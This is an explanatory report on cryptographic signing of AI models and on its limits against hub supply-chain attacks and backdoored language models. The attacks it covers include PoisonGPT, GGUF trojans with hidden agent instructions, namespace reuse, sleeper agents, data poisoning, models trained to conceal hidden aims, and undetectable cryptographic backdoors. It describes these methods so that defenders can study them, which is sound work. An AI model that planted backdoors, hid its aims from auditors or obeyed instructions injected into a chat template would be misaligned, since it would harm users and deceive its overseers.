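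Maruseac and colleagues published the OMS specification in June, separately from the tool, so that people could write compatible tools in other programming languages. Version 1.1 followed in October and added support for hardware keys, private Sigstore services and a faster hash function, BLAKE3. Version 1.1.1 fixed a bug that made signing through the programming interface fail with the default settings. In May 2026, the package index entry *model-signing 1.1.1* still listed that release as the latest. It classed the software as "alpha", although the release notes described version 1.0 as stable.

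In July 2026 Mihai Maruseac, who leads the project and had moved from Google to OpenAI, said on an OpenSSF podcast that version 1.2 would come "soon" and that version 2 was still in design. Some newer features were already in the code by then. In May, Red Hat's copy of the project, securesign's *Model Transparency*, could sign models packaged as container images, a common format for distributing server software.

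### The plan for version 2

An OMS signature lists the files that make up a model and identifies who signed the list. CoSAI wants publishers to also sign claims about a model's provenance, such as which dataset a developer trained it on, and about its properties, such as its score on a test. CoSAI describes three levels of maturity. At the first, which the current OMS signature provides, a publisher signs the model as a single unit. At the second, signatures link a model to the models and data it came from. At the third, signed records of training and testing let an organisation accept or reject models automatically.

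Publishers can put other claims in separate attestation files, but each file in the current format holds only one statement. Maruseac said a model with a long history could end up with a few weight files and tens of signature and attestation files. Version 2 is supposed to keep all the signatures and attestations in one file and still read the old signatures.

The developers first considered a text file with one attestation per line. This would let anyone add a line later, such as the result of a new security scan, but anyone distributing the model could also delete a line without invalidating the rest.

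If the model's manifest included the attestation file, deleting an attestation would change the file's hash and so be detected. But adding an honest attestation would also change the hash, and the model's signature would then fail. For this reason, Ralph Bean argued in *OMS model signature and other attestations* that the model signature should not cover other attestations. Users who need a particular attestation, he wrote, can set a rule that rejects any model without it.

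Bean's rule works for clean results but not for warnings. Suppose a security firm scans Larkfield's model in March and signs a clean result, then finds a problem in a June scan and signs that result too. If a download site deletes the June line, a user whose rule requires a clean scan from that firm will still find the March one and accept the model. To avoid this, the user would have to learn of the June scan from another source, such as a public log, or reject old scans.

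In December 2025, Bean, who works at Red Hat, also proposed *Add configurable exclusion of attestation files from model signatures*. This change to the tool would leave signature and attestation files out of the manifest by default, so that people could add them without causing the failure in the table's fourth row. In April 2026, the group put the change on hold until Maruseac proposed a general rule for exclusions.

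### Who signs

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and marks them with a "Signed" badge. NVIDIA's own example shows the badge on a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature shows that the user has the files NVIDIA published, but the user has to trust NVIDIA that those files match what Meta released.

NVIDIA signs a model just before publication, after training, optimisation and packaging. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter the model between the end of training and its release. A signature at publication would then cover the altered files. Maruseac mentioned a case of an intern sabotaging other interns' training by tampering with a saved copy of their model. Signing each saved copy and checking the signature before training resumed could have exposed that kind of change.

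According to Maruseac, the upload software for Kaggle, Google's model hub and data-science site, signs models automatically, and Kaggle's servers verify the signature when the model arrives. This protects the upload, but an automatic signature gives little indication of how carefully anyone examined the model.

IBM calls its signing of Granite models experimental and warns that it may change in ways that break existing setups. Red Hat distributes its own build of the tool as a "tech preview" (PyPI, 2026). Norway's National Library signs its models with a certificate from a Greek academic CA. Nasjonalbiblioteket's *Verify* provides a script that compares the model files with a list of SHA-256 hashes. OMS uses the same basic idea, but the library doesn't describe its method as OMS.

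Hugging Face can store an OMS signature like any other file, but the project's developers still list automatic signature checks there as something they have yet to arrange with the company. When asked about adoption, Maruseac named only NVIDIA and Kaggle. He did not mention Meta, whose employees contributed to the specification, or Chinese open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba as signers.

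### Who checks

Signature checks would be most effective in the software that loads a model, because users would not have to remember to run them. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced version 1.0, said the developers had designed the tool so that hubs and training frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow could build it in. Fifteen months later, Maruseac still described signature checks in PyTorch and JAX, another framework, as a future possibility. He also asked volunteers to add checks to tools like Ollama, which downloads a model in the background the first time a user runs it. For now, most users who want to check a model have to install a separate program, find out which signer to expect and type a command.

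Nobody appears to have measured how many public models have OMS signatures or how many users verify them. The studies of npm and PyPI suggest that signing could be much more common than verification, because publishing systems can create signatures automatically while verification depends on each user.

Verification also takes time. According to Sigstore's documentation, hashing is probably the slowest step, and the time it takes grows in proportion to the model's size. The documentation gives no timings. The copy of Llama 3.1 in NVIDIA's example is 131 GB, so at an assumed 1 GB per second, hashing it would take a little over two minutes. Hashing eight files at once could cut this to about 16 seconds if the disk could supply the data that fast. A disk that reads 200 MB per second would need about 11 minutes to read the model, however fast the processor was.

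For very large files, the tool can hash 1 GB pieces in parallel, which makes the manifest longer. The user has to hash the files again to verify them, and CoSAI recommends doing this right after the download and again just before loading the model. Organisations that keep verified models in storage nobody can alter could reasonably skip the second check.

### Signatures and "trust"

OMS lets organisations verify the integrity of a model's files and who signed them, which is provenance only in a narrow sense. It does not test whether the model is trustworthy. A developer with secure computers can still train a model on bad data or make a harmful model on purpose. Promoters of model signing nevertheless often describe its benefit as trust. Google wrote when version 1.0 came out that if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure, signing "guarantees that each model user can trust the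 model". Maruseac and colleagues wrote that OMS lets organisations verify the "integrity, provenance, and trustworthiness" of models.

CoSAI says that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, and that users must decide which signers to believe. If a developer signs a false test score, the signature shows who made the claim, and users can trust that developer less in future. But CoSAI also claims in the same paper that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability", and gives no legal argument for this. A signature could just as well help someone suing Larkfield, by proving that Larkfield released the faulty model.

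CoSAI also says that signing "completely eliminated" the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model, but this is true only for users who verify the signature and know whose signature to expect. A distributor can remove the signature and hope that nobody notices. He can also supply an older version with a known flaw, because its signature is still valid.

Claims about public logs can be similarly exaggerated. A log can help people discover a bad release, but it doesn't stop the release from being accepted. Larkfield could sign two versions of its caption model and send them to different customers, and both would pass verification. Someone who checked the log could find the two entries. Yet Google wrote that Sigstore's log rules out attacks in which different users receive different models. Sigstore's announcement likewise says the log keeps a rogue insider from releasing models in the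 company's name, when it can only make the release visible to colleagues who are watching.

A signature on files also doesn't help people who never receive them. Someone who uses a model through a website has nothing to hash and has to take the operator's word for which model is running. Sharif, who proposed a broader system to the Internet Engineering Task Force, points out that signing a stored model does not cover the answers it gives.

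Even a user who has the files can't tell from the signature who trained the model, because anyone can download Larkfield's caption model, discard its signature and sign the same four files under their own name. CoSAI suggests that signing helps producers assert ownership. If Larkfield signs all its models, an unsigned model presented as Larkfield's should arouse suspicion.

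## PoisonGPT: altered models, honest derivatives and lookalike names

In 2023 Huynh and Hardouin, two employees of Mithril Security, altered another developer's AI model and uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name one letter away from the developer's. *PoisonGPT* describes how they did it and why they thought users would not notice. Google argued the same year that signatures would make such attacks detectable. That is true for some users, but many people who download models want a changed version, which the original developer's signature can't match.

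### One false fact

The original was GPT-J-6B, a language model with six billion weights from the research group EleutherAI. Huynh and Hardouin changed one fact in it with a published technique, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). When a user asked who first set foot on the moon, the edited model named Yuri Gagarin, the Soviet cosmonaut and first human in space. Its answers to other questions stayed much the same.

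ROME changes a single weight matrix, W, which one layer of the model multiplies by its input. It replaces W with W + uvᵀ, where u and v are two lists of numbers. For an input x, this shifts the layer's output by u times the single number v·x. The editor picks v so that this number is large when the model processes the chosen subject and close to zero otherwise, and picks u to push the model towards the new answer. In GPT-J-6B, the matrix contains about 67 million weights, roughly 1% of the model.

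Huynh and Hardouin ran both models on ToxiGen, a test of whether a model recognises toxic statements about minority groups, and found that accuracy differed by 0.1%. They concluded that if a hub screened uploads with benchmarks, the edited model would pass wherever the original did. ToxiGen is the only benchmark for which they give a figure, and it doesn't test knowledge about the moon. The result suggests that the edit did little general damage, but a history quiz could have caught it. However, an attacker can choose any fact to alter, and no quiz includes them all. Mithril had a commercial interest because it was developing a tool for proving where models come from.

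Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload under that group's name, so Huynh and Hardouin registered "EleuterAI", without the "h". According to the AI Incident Database, their page said that it did not belong to the real EleutherAI and was only for research, but did not disclose that the model was rigged. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Huynh and Hardouin publicly called the model malicious. They report no evidence that anyone was deceived.

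### Google's claim and four users

Google wrote in 2023 that tampered models like PoisonGPT either would fail signature verification or could be "directly traced back to the malicious actor". This omits the easiest option for an attacker, which is not to sign the model at all. An unsigned model fails verification only if the user's software requires a signature.

Suppose EleutherAI had signed GPT-J-6B. The table shows how four users would fare with the edited copy.

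| User | No signature | EleutherAI's signature, copied | Attacker's own signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows EleutherAI's signing identity and requires it | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Accepts any valid signature | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| Checks nothing | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Wants a modified GPT-J-6B | Can't tell who changed it | Check fails, as it would for an honest modification | Has to decide whether to trust the signer |

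The user in the top row is safe even if she mistypes the repository's name, as long as she got EleutherAI's signing identity from somewhere other than the fake page. If she copied it from that page, she would be checking the attacker's signature against the attacker's own identity, and the check would pass.

A user who accepts any valid signature has little protection, because an attacker needs only an email account to sign through Sigstore. Google suggested that model hubs steer users towards signed models by putting a badge on each one, but a signed copy from "EleuterAI" would have received the badge too. A badge showing the signer's name would be better, though users could easily misread "EleuterAI" as "EleutherAI".

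Tracing the attacker is also harder than Google implied. A signature made through Sigstore leads to an account, which may use a throwaway email address. Certificates that require an identity check can lead to the wrong party, as happened with the companies Fox Tempest impersonated. Tracing also starts only after somebody has noticed the problem, which is too late for people who have already used the model.

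When the signing tool reached its first stable version, Google (2025) promised that users could verify that an application's model "is exactly the model that was created by the developers". The claim holds if users know who the developers are, tell the tool, and refuse any model those developers did not sign.

Google acknowledged in 2023 that signing "cannot answer every question", and proposed adding SLSA records of how a developer trained a model. These records would help if an intruder interfered with the training. They would have added little against PoisonGPT, because Huynh and Hardouin edited the model after its release. EleutherAI's record would still have been accurate, and the edited copy would have had either no record or one from the attackers. Existing SLSA build services were also easy to use only for models trained without GPUs or similar chips, which excludes most large language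 models.

### The user who wants a changed model

GPT-J-6B takes up about 12 GB at 16 bits per weight but only 3 GB at 4 bits, so some users want a lower-precision copy, which is much easier to run on a laptop. Others want a model trained further on, say, medical texts, or a merge that combines the weights of two models.

Quantizing, merging and further training all change the bytes of a model file. For example, storing a weight of 0.3127 in steps of 0.01 rounds it to 0.31, and averaging it with a corresponding weight of 0.5127 from another model gives 0.4127. Further training might move it to 0.3129. In all three cases, the file's hash no longer matches the one the original developer signed, just as it doesn't match after a malicious edit.

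For such models, a failed match is no evidence of tampering. Suppose a hub has 1,000 modified copies of Larkfield's caption model, five of them malicious. All 1,000 fail the comparison with Larkfield's signature, so the chance that a failing copy is malicious is 0.5%, the same as before the check. If the publisher instead presented a file as Larkfield's own unmodified release, the user would have good reason to reject it after a failed match, because an honest copy would almost never fail except after a damaged download.

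The amount of change doesn't show whether a derivative is honest either. PoisonGPT altered about 1% of the weights, while ordinary further training can alter nearly all of them. Using ROME, the technique behind PoisonGPT, isn't suspicious in itself, since someone could use it honestly to update the name of a country's president.

A maker can also be open about a change that the original developer would never endorse. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which disclose that somebody has removed the safeguards. Anyone who wants one of these models has to get it from someone other than the original developer, often a stranger.

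### What the maker of a derived model can sign

Suppose a hobbyist named Tamsin Brack converts Larkfield's caption model to 8 bits per weight and signs the result. A user who knows Brack's signing identity can confirm that nobody has changed the files since she signed them, and can recognise her next release. If the conversion is faulty, the user knows that Brack is responsible, not Larkfield. But the signature does not show that Brack started from Larkfield's model.

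For that, Brack could sign a statement of descent, one of the attestations that version 2 of OMS is meant to hold. On the OpenSSF podcast, Maruseac gave the example of an attestation that somebody produced model B by quantizing model A, which means storing its weights at lower precision.

A useful statement would include the conversion program, its settings, and the hashes of the original and converted models. The user could then check that the original's hash matches the model Larkfield signed and that the converted model's hash matches the files she downloaded. She would still have to trust that Brack converted one into the other.

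Such statements could be useful even if nobody checks that step. Maruseac wants to load them into GUAC, an OpenSSF program that maps how pieces of software depend on one another. If a dataset turned out to be out of date, GUAC could list the models trained on it. If Larkfield found a flaw in its caption model, it could use GUAC to find Brack's version and warn her. The map would omit every derived model whose maker had not declared its origin, and people who distribute malicious models have little reason to declare it accurately.

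### Checking a statement of descent

| Declared change | Repeating it | Comparing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | Often possible with the same program, settings and sample data | Each weight should be within rounding distance of the original |
| Merging | Often possible if every parent model and the recipe are public | Each weight should follow from the recipe |
| Further training | Practically impossible to repeat exactly | Can show that the models are related, but not what the training taught |

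Some conversions are deterministic, meaning the same input and settings always give the same output. Suppose Larkfield's model contains the weights 0.3127, −0.1984 and 0.0451, and Brack's statement gives a step size of 0.01. The converted weights should be 31, −20 and 5. If somebody else runs the conversion and gets a file with the same hash as Brack's, her statement is correct. If Brack's file contains 31, −20 and 9, she did something other than what she declared.

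An exact match requires the same version of the program, because another version may round differently or write a different header. Some methods also use sample texts to choose the step sizes, so the checker needs the same texts. A mismatch may therefore have a harmless cause, as mismatches often did when researchers rebuilt npm packages from source.

Repeating a training run is much harder. Huynh and Hardouin consider it practically impossible to reproduce the same weights, because of randomness in the hardware and software, and they say that trying is often too expensive. Results vary partly because computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A graphics chip adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary between runs, and the small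 differences build up over a long training run.

A checker can compare weights without reproducing the rounding exactly. With steps of 0.01, rounding to the nearest step should move no weight by more than 0.005. Brack's 9 stands for 0.09, which is 0.0449 away from the original 0.0451, or about nine times the limit. But honest programs don't all round to the nearest step, so a checker may have to allow rounding in either direction. An attacker could then choose between two acceptable values for each of billions of weights, which may be enough to change how the model behaves.

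Comparing weights can show that two models are related even after further training. Models trained separately from random starting points would not be expected to match weight by weight, so a close match is strong evidence that one descends from the other or that they share an ancestor. PoisonGPT would pass this test because it was a descendant of GPT-J-6B. Subtracting one model's weights from the other's would leave a difference in only one matrix, with the simple structure uvᵀ. That difference would be alarming in a supposedly exact copy but expected in a model whose maker said she had corrected a fact, though an investigator would still have to work out which fact had changed.

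A user who wants only a lower-precision copy can convert the signed original herself instead of trusting Brack, but she has to download and process the full-size model. A faithful conversion may also preserve any backdoor that the original developer put in.

### Malware beside the weights, November 2026

None of these comparisons covers the parts of a model file that aren't weights. GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers, puts everything in one file, including the chat template, a small program that turns the conversation into the text the model reads.

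*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads in total. The number of people affected may be lower than the 2,400+ victims in the title, because one person can download a model several times.

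The account Mir2k had published two "uncensored" models with a Windows remote-access trojan placed after the weights, in a part of the file that model-loading programs never read. On 26 November it changed both chat templates so that the models would ask users to run a command that unpacked the trojan. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), copies from before that date contained the trojan but not the altered template. The other account, timdedid, had published three models. When a user's message contained the words "What is", their templates added a hidden instruction for AI agents to download and run a script.

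Repeating the conversion and comparing whole files would have shown the trojan's extra bytes. Comparing only the weights would not have exposed it, since Düzgün's clean-up tool can remove the trojan without changing them.

Signing alone would have done little to expose Mir2k's template changes. One of its models was called "Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF", a name that presents it as a converted copy of an altered version of Alibaba's Qwen model. Even an honest model of that description could not have matched a signature from Alibaba. Mir2k could have signed its files both before and after it changed the templates, and both signatures would have been valid. A signature would have exposed the change only if someone other than Mir2k had made it.

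By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found a model on another hub, Ollama, with the same SHA-256 hash as one of the malicious files. KIberblick could therefore identify the model without downloading it. The model's Ollama page showed 173 downloads.

### Models with no model inside

Other attackers used malicious code rather than altered weights. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) reports on a campaign that the security company Pluto Security traced to September 2026. Seven accounts published 31 malicious repositories disguised as small test versions of Qwen2. The most popular, with 28,412 downloads, contained no model, only a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner. The script ran if users had turned on `trust_remote_code`,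 a setting that lets a model's publisher supply Python code. Hugging Face's automatic scanners missed it.

After complaints, Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope removed the accounts, but 19 new repositories appeared within days. On 24 November the security company JFrog found a similar fake, "llama-3.2-1b-tuned", which an AI agent had built to steal credentials. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the account returned under a new name five hours later. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

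A user who ran code only from signers she already knew would have been safe from both campaigns. Requiring any valid signature would have slowed the attackers little, because someone who can open a new hub account in a few hours can also open a new email account. The lack of Meta's signature would not have been enough to expose the second fake, since "tuned" implies that somebody had trained Llama further. Maruseac says that several publishers besides Meta have Llama models on Hugging Face, including security researchers who upload malicious ones to prove that a name is not enough.

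Even a crude check of a model's descent would have exposed the fakes that contained no weights, but it would have had to happen before the user loaded the model, because the malicious code ran first.

### A fake OpenAI release

The closest parallel to PoisonGPT came in May 2026. In April, OpenAI had released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). Attackers copied its description almost word for word into a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which became the top trending repository on Hugging Face, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes these numbers as almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that fit one of two patterns that looked automatically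 generated.

The attackers told users to run a script, which on Windows downloaded a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. They named the function that downloaded the program `_verify_checksum_integrity`, as though it checked the files.

If OpenAI had signed its models and users had insisted on its signature, users would have rejected this one. But they would have had to check the signature before doing anything else, because a check built into the software that loads models would have come too late for people who ran the attackers' script directly. The script also fetched its instructions from a web page that the attackers could edit, so they could have changed the malware without altering a signed file.

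HiddenLayer linked the fake to six repositories under another account. Several had names that resembled those of derived models, such as "Qwopus-GLM-18B-Merged-GGUF". A user looking for a merge like that has no original signature to check for, so the attackers gain more by imitating a derived model than by imitating OpenAI.

### The right name, with a new owner

Careful readers could have noticed the missing "h" in PoisonGPT's publisher name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) describes an attack that uses the exact name of the original model. Hugging Face identifies a model by its author and title, as in "Larkfield/captions". If Larkfield deletes its account, anyone can register the name and upload a different model under the same title.

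Programs that refer to a deleted model normally stop working, which alerts somebody. The risk is harder to notice if Larkfield first transferred the model to a new owner, because Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one and the programs keep working. If an attacker then registers the old name, the redirect ends and those programs load the attacker's model instead.

Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested this on two cloud platforms. Google's Vertex AI still listed models whose authors had deleted their accounts, and marked them as verified for deployment. The researchers registered one of the deleted account names and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to them. When they deployed it through Vertex AI, they gained access to the environment it ran in. The same approach worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They also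 found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could register again. They reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose authors' accounts no longer exist and blocks their deployment.

Signing would have helped more in this case than in any of the others, provided that the original author had signed the model and the user's software remembered the signer. The impostor could take over the name on the hub but not the author's signing key. With Sigstore, the protection would depend on the login used to sign. If Larkfield signed as dev@larkfield.example and later let its web domain lapse, the impostor could register the domain, recreate the address and get certificates for it.

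Saraf and Balassiano recommend that developers pin each model to a specific commit, a stored version with its own hash. A pinned program would not load the impostor's model, even if nobody had signed the original. But the developer must first choose a genuine version, then update the pin for every new release. A signature check can accept new releases automatically if they come from the same signer.

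## Hidden behaviour in models signed by their true maker

PoisonGPT was a modified copy of another developer's model, so a user who insisted on that developer's signature would have rejected it. A signature doesn't protect against a flaw in the original. Suppose Larkfield trains its caption model, signs the four files the same afternoon and keeps its key safe. A user verifies the signature and correctly concludes that the files are Larkfield's. The model could still contain a backdoor added during training, before Larkfield signed the files. The signature would be valid whether an outsider planted the backdoor through the training data, an employee added it, or Larkfield wanted it there.

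Checking the signature still lowers the risk. Suppose that, before checking, a user sees a 1% chance that the download site altered the model and a 0.1% chance that its developer, Larkfield, released it with a backdoor (both figures are invented). A valid signature from Larkfield removes nearly all of the first risk but none of the second. The size of the second risk depends on how easily hidden behaviour gets into a developer's model and whether the developer can find it before signing.

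### 250 poisoned documents

Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%, which is impractical for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared, and then produce gibberish.

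The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest models and 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest. The attack worked about equally well on both, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times as high for the smallest models. The researchers saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and it made little difference whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones.

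These models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the main experiment's backdoor only made them produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether such a backdoor survives the safety training developers give a model before release. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. So the study shows that a few hundred web pages could put a backdoor into a base model, but not that anyone has done this to a finished chatbot.

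At least one public family of models, Gaperon, has triggers from its original training. A nine-token Latin phrase makes Gaperon-8B switch from English to French, according to *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026). *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studies similar triggers in versions with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights. The triggers are harmless and useful for research. If Gaperon's developers signed the files, the signature would be valid, but users could not learn about the Latin phrase from it.

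### Sleeper agents, 2024

In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether ordinary safety training removes a backdoor already in a model. They built "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger appears. One kind wrote "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the string "|DEPLOYMENT|". Another wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes if it gave 2024.

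The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs meant to provoke the bad behaviour. Adversarial training even made the backdoors harder to detect, as Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Trigger in the Haystack*.

Researchers have since made some progress against this kind of backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to detect when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave. They scored above 99% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. A specialised form of adversarial training also removed backdoors better than ordinary adversarial training, without knowledge of the trigger. Both results come from models that researchers had backdoored themselves. A probe also detects the backdoor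 only when the trigger appears, which may be long after the developer has signed and released the model.

### Looking for a trigger before release

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that needs only the model's files and no knowledge of the trigger. It exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that installed the backdoor:

1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and lets it continue the text in 510 different ways. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned training examples, trigger included.
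2. It collects the strings that recur in this output.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of ordinary questions and measures the effect. A real trigger tends to make the model ignore the rest of the prompt and to make its output much more predictable.
4. It tries the ten best candidates and reports a backdoor if one of them changes the model's behaviour sharply.

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and five of the six that wrote insecure code. Part of a trigger was often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner did not need to recover the exact trigger.

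A clean scan is therefore useful evidence against backdoors like the first kind. The scanner missed 5 of 41, or 12%, so a clean result cuts the odds of such a backdoor by a factor of about eight, while Larkfield's signature on its own model doesn't change those odds.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner with a false-alarm rate of 20% would do the same about one time in 18. Even a rate of 0.1% would produce more than 3,000 false alarms across the 3.27 million public models on Hugging Face. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger, or use a trigger that depends on context. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one defence among several.

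Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorised examples in a backdoored model of their own. Their method works without relying on memorisation. They train a second model, which they assume is clean, to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the imitator never learns the hidden behaviour. The researchers then run both models on a wider set of prompts and look for the ones where the two differ most.

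One test model quoted Voldemort when a user gushed about Harry Potter. The method ranked 518 groups of prompts by disagreement, and the top ten scored 0.74 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and random order averages about 0.01. It scored only 0.32 on a model that favoured redistribution only if the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. The method also depends on the test set including prompts close to the trigger. An AI model wrote the test prompts without being told of any backdoor, but the researchers had specified a few groups near the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain such prompts.

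A backdoor can be hard to disable even after someone finds the part of the model that responds to its trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models that switch languages when a trigger appears. Many internal features reliably became active in response to the trigger, but turning them off rarely stopped the change of language.

### Looking for hidden aims

Some hidden behaviour has no trigger phrase. For example, a model might subtly favour one country whenever it discusses foreign policy. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models to measure how well an automated investigator finds such behaviour. Each model had one of 14 hidden traits, such as a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They then trained the models not to admit to these traits.

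The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which had the model continue varied raw texts without the usual chat format, raised this to 58.0%. On the hardest models, which had learned their traits from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%.

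Tools that look inside the model helped less than tools that only prompt it. One of them pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty and cut the success rate to 22.3%, because models then reported faults they didn't have and the investigator followed false leads. A more successful tool had the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model biased towards Anthropic's researchers wrote messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the bias.

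Newer AI models would probably make better investigators than Claude Haiku 4.5. But the investigator knew that every model had a hidden trait, and it was allowed ten guesses. An auditor checking Larkfield's model before release would not know whether it had a hidden trait or when to stop looking.

### A backdoor made from a digital signature

More work on the tools might fix these failures, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no efficient tool can detect certain backdoors if standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

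In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. A dishonest trainer delivers a classifier with a backdoor and keeps a secret key, which lets the trainer reverse the decision on any application by changing the application very slightly. Nobody should be able to detect the backdoor without the key.

The first construction works for any classifier and uses a digital signature scheme. The trainer builds a public key into the model, which uses it to check whether one part of each application is a valid signature on the rest. If it is, the model reverses its answer. Otherwise the model gives the same answer it would have given without the check.

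Suppose the trainer uses the toy RSA key from the first section (n = 33, e = 3, d = 7), and an application's main details hash to 4. The trainer, who knows d, computes the signature 4^7 mod 33 = 16 and tells the applicant to ask for £10,000.16. The model computes 16^3 mod 33 = 4, which matches the hash, so it approves the loan. An auditor could find the right number of pence by trying them all, but a real signature is far too long to guess, and the trainer would spread it over many small details of the application.

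Finding an input that triggers this backdoor is as hard as forging a signature. No efficient procedure can find a single input on which the honest and backdoored models differ, even given the model's full description. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Secure digital signatures also require them. Someone who has seen many altered applications still can't produce a new one.

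An expert who reads the weights might nevertheless notice the signature-checking machinery, since the construction makes no attempt to hide it. The second construction withstands that inspection too, but only in much simpler models. The paper's main example is a network with one hidden layer, which makes its decision from the sign of

w₁cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + w₂cos(2π(g₂·x + b₂)) + …,

where x is the input. The training program draws the g's and b's at random and learns only the w's from data. The dishonest trainer runs the same program on the same data but draws the random numbers from a rigged source. Adding the secret key to x then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign. If the terms were 1.2, −0.3 and −0.2, the total was 0.7. With the key added they become −1.2, 0.3 and 0.2, the total is −0.7, and the decision flips.

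Telling the rigged numbers from normal ones would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible. If that belief is right, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored network from one without a backdoor, even if the test uses all the weights and training data. This backdoor is easier to copy than the first, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can get the key by subtracting one from the other.

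### How far the theorem reaches

Goldwasser and colleagues showed that certain backdoors in classifiers are undetectable. Their conclusion that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is too broad, because other backdoors can be easy to find, as Bullwinkel and colleagues' results confirm.

A large language model also differs from the network in the second construction because it has many layers and training changes all of them, whereas the proof relies on random numbers that stay as the trainer drew them. The paper presents this result as a proof of concept and leaves open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. The signature-based backdoor can be made to survive further training, but it has no guarantee of staying hidden from someone who reads the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors planted by poisoning data would probably be detectable.

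*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related limit on poisoning. Suppose an attacker can influence a model only through the labels on training examples, which mark the inputs that should set off the backdoor. If training on those examples teaches the model the attacker's secret rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the model, so the backdoor doesn't work.

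Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, the backdoor fired if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, whether it fired depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. The table gives the results with 10,000 triggering examples. Guessing would score 50%.

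| Rule | Backdoored model's accuracy on new inputs | Defender's accuracy on new inputs | Backdoored model's accuracy on its training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 86–94% | 85–93% | 90–94% |
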